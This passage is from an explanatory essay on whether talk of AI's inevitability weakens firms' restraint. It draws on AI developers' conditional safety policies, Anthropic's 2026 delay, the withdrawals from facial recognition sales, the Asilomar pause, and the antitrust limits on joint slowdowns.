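The argument can also be stronger than its critics allow. If the rival is certain to sell its system, and that system makes twice as many mistakes as the company's, it will wrongly refuse 8,000 claims in two years. The company would then do less harm by selling its own system, provided this kept the rival's off the market.

The argument is much weaker for most firms that deploy AI than for firms that sell it. If an insurer chooses not to use such a system to decide its customers' claims, its rivals can't refuse those claims unless the customers switch. If 10% of them leave for insurers that settle faster, people still decide the claims of the other 90%.

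Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the third premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in defending this strategy, but his account at least describes a specific way for one firm's conduct to influence others.

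A firm's example can also encourage others to race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as to set standards, and so encourages others to do both. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

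The argument can become true if every company accepts it. Ten software companies might each sell the faulty system because the other nine would. Each could honestly say that its own refusal would have changed nothing, although no insurer would have had the system if all ten had refused. Even when the argument is correct, it only concerns the total amount of harm. An insurer that refuses a valid claim still owes the customer the money, whatever other insurers do.

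### The threshold example in reverse

The earlier threshold example, in which a forecast raised adoption from 20% to 80%, can also work in reverse. Suppose the industry has 100 firms and everyone expects 80 to adopt. Of those 80, 20 will adopt regardless, and the other 60 will adopt only if they expect at least 50 firms to do so.

If 30 of the conditional firms promise to abstain and everyone believes them, expected adoption falls to 50, which is just enough to keep the other 30 adopting. If 31 promise, expected adoption falls to 49, the remaining 29 lose their reason to adopt, and adoption ends at 20. Nobody then has to enforce the promises, because no conditional firm wants AI when it expects only 20 others to have it.

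Firms in a smaller group would probably break their promises to abstain. If only 20 firms promised, they would expect 60 others to adopt AI, and each would be better off adopting it too. Firms can avoid this risk by promising to abstain only if 30 others make the same promise. A firm that signs early can then still adopt AI if too few others join.

Firms also have to believe the promises. If they think each promise has a 60% chance of being kept, 51 firms must promise to bring expected adoption below 50. At 50%, even promises from all 60 conditional firms are not enough, because expected adoption would still be 50. A speaker who convinces firms that nobody will keep such promises can therefore make the promises ineffective without changing anything else about the industry.

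All this assumes that firms can still choose. An insurer that has bought a claims system and dismissed its claims handlers may keep the system even if it expects only 20 other firms to have one. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before they have invested in it and grown used to it. A firm may regain some of that freedom when its contract comes up for renewal, if it has kept enough staff to manage without the system.

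Promises to hold back also fail in a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier, where a firm gained $2.50 for each task it automated, whatever its rivals did. A tax or penalty of more than $2.50 per automated task would make holding back the more profitable choice.

### What AI developers promise if a rival goes ahead

The largest AI developers have published safety policies that describe how they would respond to less careful rivals. These policies cover building and releasing powerful models, not buying software as an insurer might, but few companies in any industry have been as open about how they would react to competitors.

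In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

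Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

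Anthropic's reason is the stronger version of the replacement argument. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up an unconditional commitment based on a forecast about its rivals.

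The July version makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
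- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of obtaining it about all four. And if every developer adopted the same clause and nothing else, each could wait for the others to show that they were safe. Anthropic's policy also lists safeguards that the company plans to maintain whatever its rivals do, and an April 2026 revision made clear that the company may pause in other circumstances too.

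Critics disagree about whether the change was a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has withdrawn its promise not to release potentially unsafe models and will keep pace with its competitors. He also says it would not delay even if it failed to match careful competitors. The July text is stricter than he suggests, since it promises a delay if all competitors are careful, with an exception only for a single better safeguard. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, considers honesty about constraints better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

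GovAI's first point fits the threshold example, where a promise that nobody believes has no effect. GovAI's fear also fits the example, because Anthropic told every other developer through its rewrite that one fewer company would hold back unconditionally.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic has since held back when its conditional commitments may not have required it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had postponed training to improve the model's security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to public release and a limit on employees' use. Johnson quotes Amodei referring to recent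 pauses in both release and internal use, so the two reports may describe several decisions.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days. One would expect this difference from a company that wants a rule for everyone but doesn't want to bear the full burden of it alone.

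Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not punish the delay that morning, but they may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have made its technology seem more valuable.

It is too early to know whether other developers will follow. Amodei hopes they will, but in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that companies can choose the pace and manner of development but should not try to stop it. Although Amodei had just announced some restraint, a reader who remembers only the word "infeasible" may conclude that restraint is pointless.

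### Facial recognition after 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition within four days of each other. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred American police from using its Rekognition software for one year, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not until a national law governed its use.

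The three promises had different conditions and different outcomes. Congress passed no such law during the year Amazon had set for its ban, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice. Microsoft went further in 2022, when it withdrew tools that were supposed to read people's emotions and required customers to apply for access to its remaining facial recognition features. IBM, which had made the broadest announcement, won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics platform that would include face matching. It said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance. Whether IBM had kept its promise depended on what "general-purpose" meant. Amazon and Microsoft partly avoided that question by naming the customers they would not serve.

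Police departments could still buy facial recognition elsewhere. Established suppliers such as NEC and Idemia kept selling it, and so did Clearview AI, a small company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet. Clearview's chief executive said in 2020 that the company would continue, and in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. People who had said "someone else will sell it" were right, at least about whether the police would have facial recognition.

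The companies' restraint may still have achieved something. The three were not the main suppliers to the police, so their withdrawal could not have reduced the supply much. It might have had more effect on politics, by making it harder to dismiss the technology's critics as uninformed. Several cities and states restricted police use over the following year. But San Francisco had already banned it in 2019, and the protests put pressure on both legislators and companies, so the companies' influence is hard to separate from other causes. Some places, including Virginia and New Orleans, later loosened their restrictions.

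### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists managed a more complete pause in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have linked DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

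Researchers appear to have widely followed the request. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to end most of the pause. They matched precautions to the danger of each experiment and continued to put off the most dangerous work. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, and researchers who ignored them could lose their grants.

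Asilomar shows that competing experts can hold back from work they all want to do. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same funder, and there was little money to be made from the work in 1974. Berg's group also asked for a pause only on particular experiments, until scientists could consider them at a meeting, so researchers could continue other work in the field.

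The NIH guidelines later came under more strain. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The group later said it had destroyed the material. The guidelines also did not bind private companies, although many chose to follow them.

An insurer could copy some of these conditions more easily than others. It could pause one use, such as the automatic refusal of claims, and set a date for reviewing the results of a trial, but it could not make its competitors depend on a common funder.

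### What makes a promise believable

A promise to hold back is easier to believe if outsiders can tell when the firm has broken it. "We will use AI responsibly" rules out almost nothing. An insurer could instead promise that a person will make every decision to refuse a claim until an outside auditor has published an error rate below 1% for its AI. Customers and rivals could check that promise, and the insurer could use AI for these decisions without breaking its word once the condition was met.

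Someone outside the firm then has to be able to check that it is keeping its promise. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with this access can notice a broken promise that the public would never see, but they help to reassure rivals only if they can publish what they find. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government and leading developers agreed in August 2026 on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, but the rules were not public. A competitor that can't see the rules will learn little from hearing that a model has met them.

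In September 2026, six AI companies made further promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight in a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord can still be useful if it gives outsiders a list of promises to check, but it adds no penalty for breaking them.

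Firms can create penalties by other means. A hospital's liability insurer could refuse to cover harm from a diagnostic system that the hospital had not tested on its own patients. An insurance company could promise in its contracts with business clients that people will decide all claims above $50,000, and agree to pay compensation if it breaks that promise. It could also keep its claims handlers, an expensive and visible step that would leave it able to process claims without AI. Regulators can punish a company for misleading customers, so even a voluntary promise may have legal force once the company has advertised it.

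These measures matter even if everyone adopts AI. In the earlier race between two insurers, if one could have proved it was testing fully, it would have been safer for the other to do the same.

### When competitors may agree to hold back

The threshold example suggests that firms should promise together to hold back, each on condition that enough others join. Competition law makes this difficult, because a joint promise to withhold or delay a product can be an illegal agreement to limit competition. American law does not generally punish firms for independently reaching the same decision, but without an agreement, each firm risks holding back alone.

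AI developers ran into this problem in 2026, when they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down, which could harm paying subscribers. These are allegations,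 but they show that even discussing a joint slowdown carries a legal risk.

It is reasonable to suspect that companies agreeing to slow down are also agreeing to spend less and keep newcomers out, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or self-interest is the stronger motive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts it quotes, so their answers show a range of informed opinions but can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

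The experts disagreed more about how existing law would treat a real safety agreement. Several thought that courts could assess it under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Another objected that only benefits to competition count, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. On this reading, firms that agree to wait because their products would be unsafe may have a poor legal defence, even if the same concern would be a good reason for one firm to wait on its own.

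Firms have other options. The Chamber's experts most often suggested guidance from the authorities, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert suggested a standard-setting organisation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. For insurers, developing a common test for claims software would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing not to buy any.

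A law that applies to everyone avoids the problem, because firms obey it instead of making an agreement with each other. Unlike promises, it also works in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei wants legislation to control the pace of AI development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish its own policy proposals. If claims of inevitability persuade legislators not to try to pass such a law, they could do more damage than they would inside any one firm. Leach found that the stories told at the Senate's AI hearings helped make some ways of governing AI seem infeasible.

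### Whether talk or profit wears restraint down

One view is that talk of inevitability erodes restraint by convincing firms that restraint is useless. Anthropic's rewritten policy gives this view some support, since the company weakened its commitment in response to what it expected other developers to do. But Anthropic was worried about a few particular competitors, perhaps with good reason, and did not say that AI would advance whatever anyone decided.

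The other view is that firms abandon restraint when it costs too much, whatever anyone says about the future. The older cases fit this view quite well. The companies that stopped selling facial recognition to the police had large businesses elsewhere, while Clearview, whose main customers were the police, kept selling to them. Biologists kept to their pause when there was little money in the research, but one group broke the rules that followed the pause while racing to clone a valuable gene. The developers and chatbot makers that shortened their testing also faced specific rivals and had large sums at stake.

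Each view can be right about different firms. Suppose an insurer would pay $3 million to prevent the harm that a claims-processing system might do, and would lose $1 million in profit by holding back. It should hold back if it sees more than a one in three chance that doing so will prevent the harm. A speech that lowers its estimate from 50% to 20% will therefore change its decision. If holding back would lose it $4 million instead, the speech makes no difference, because the insurer will deploy the system even if it is certain that restraint would work.

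Talk of inevitability should therefore have the most influence on firms that have moderate doubts and little to gain. These firms rarely appear in the news, because an insurer that drops a plan to hold back, for example, doesn't announce it. Famous cases tend to involve companies with a lot of money at stake, so they may make profit look more important, and talk less important, than each is for ordinary firms.
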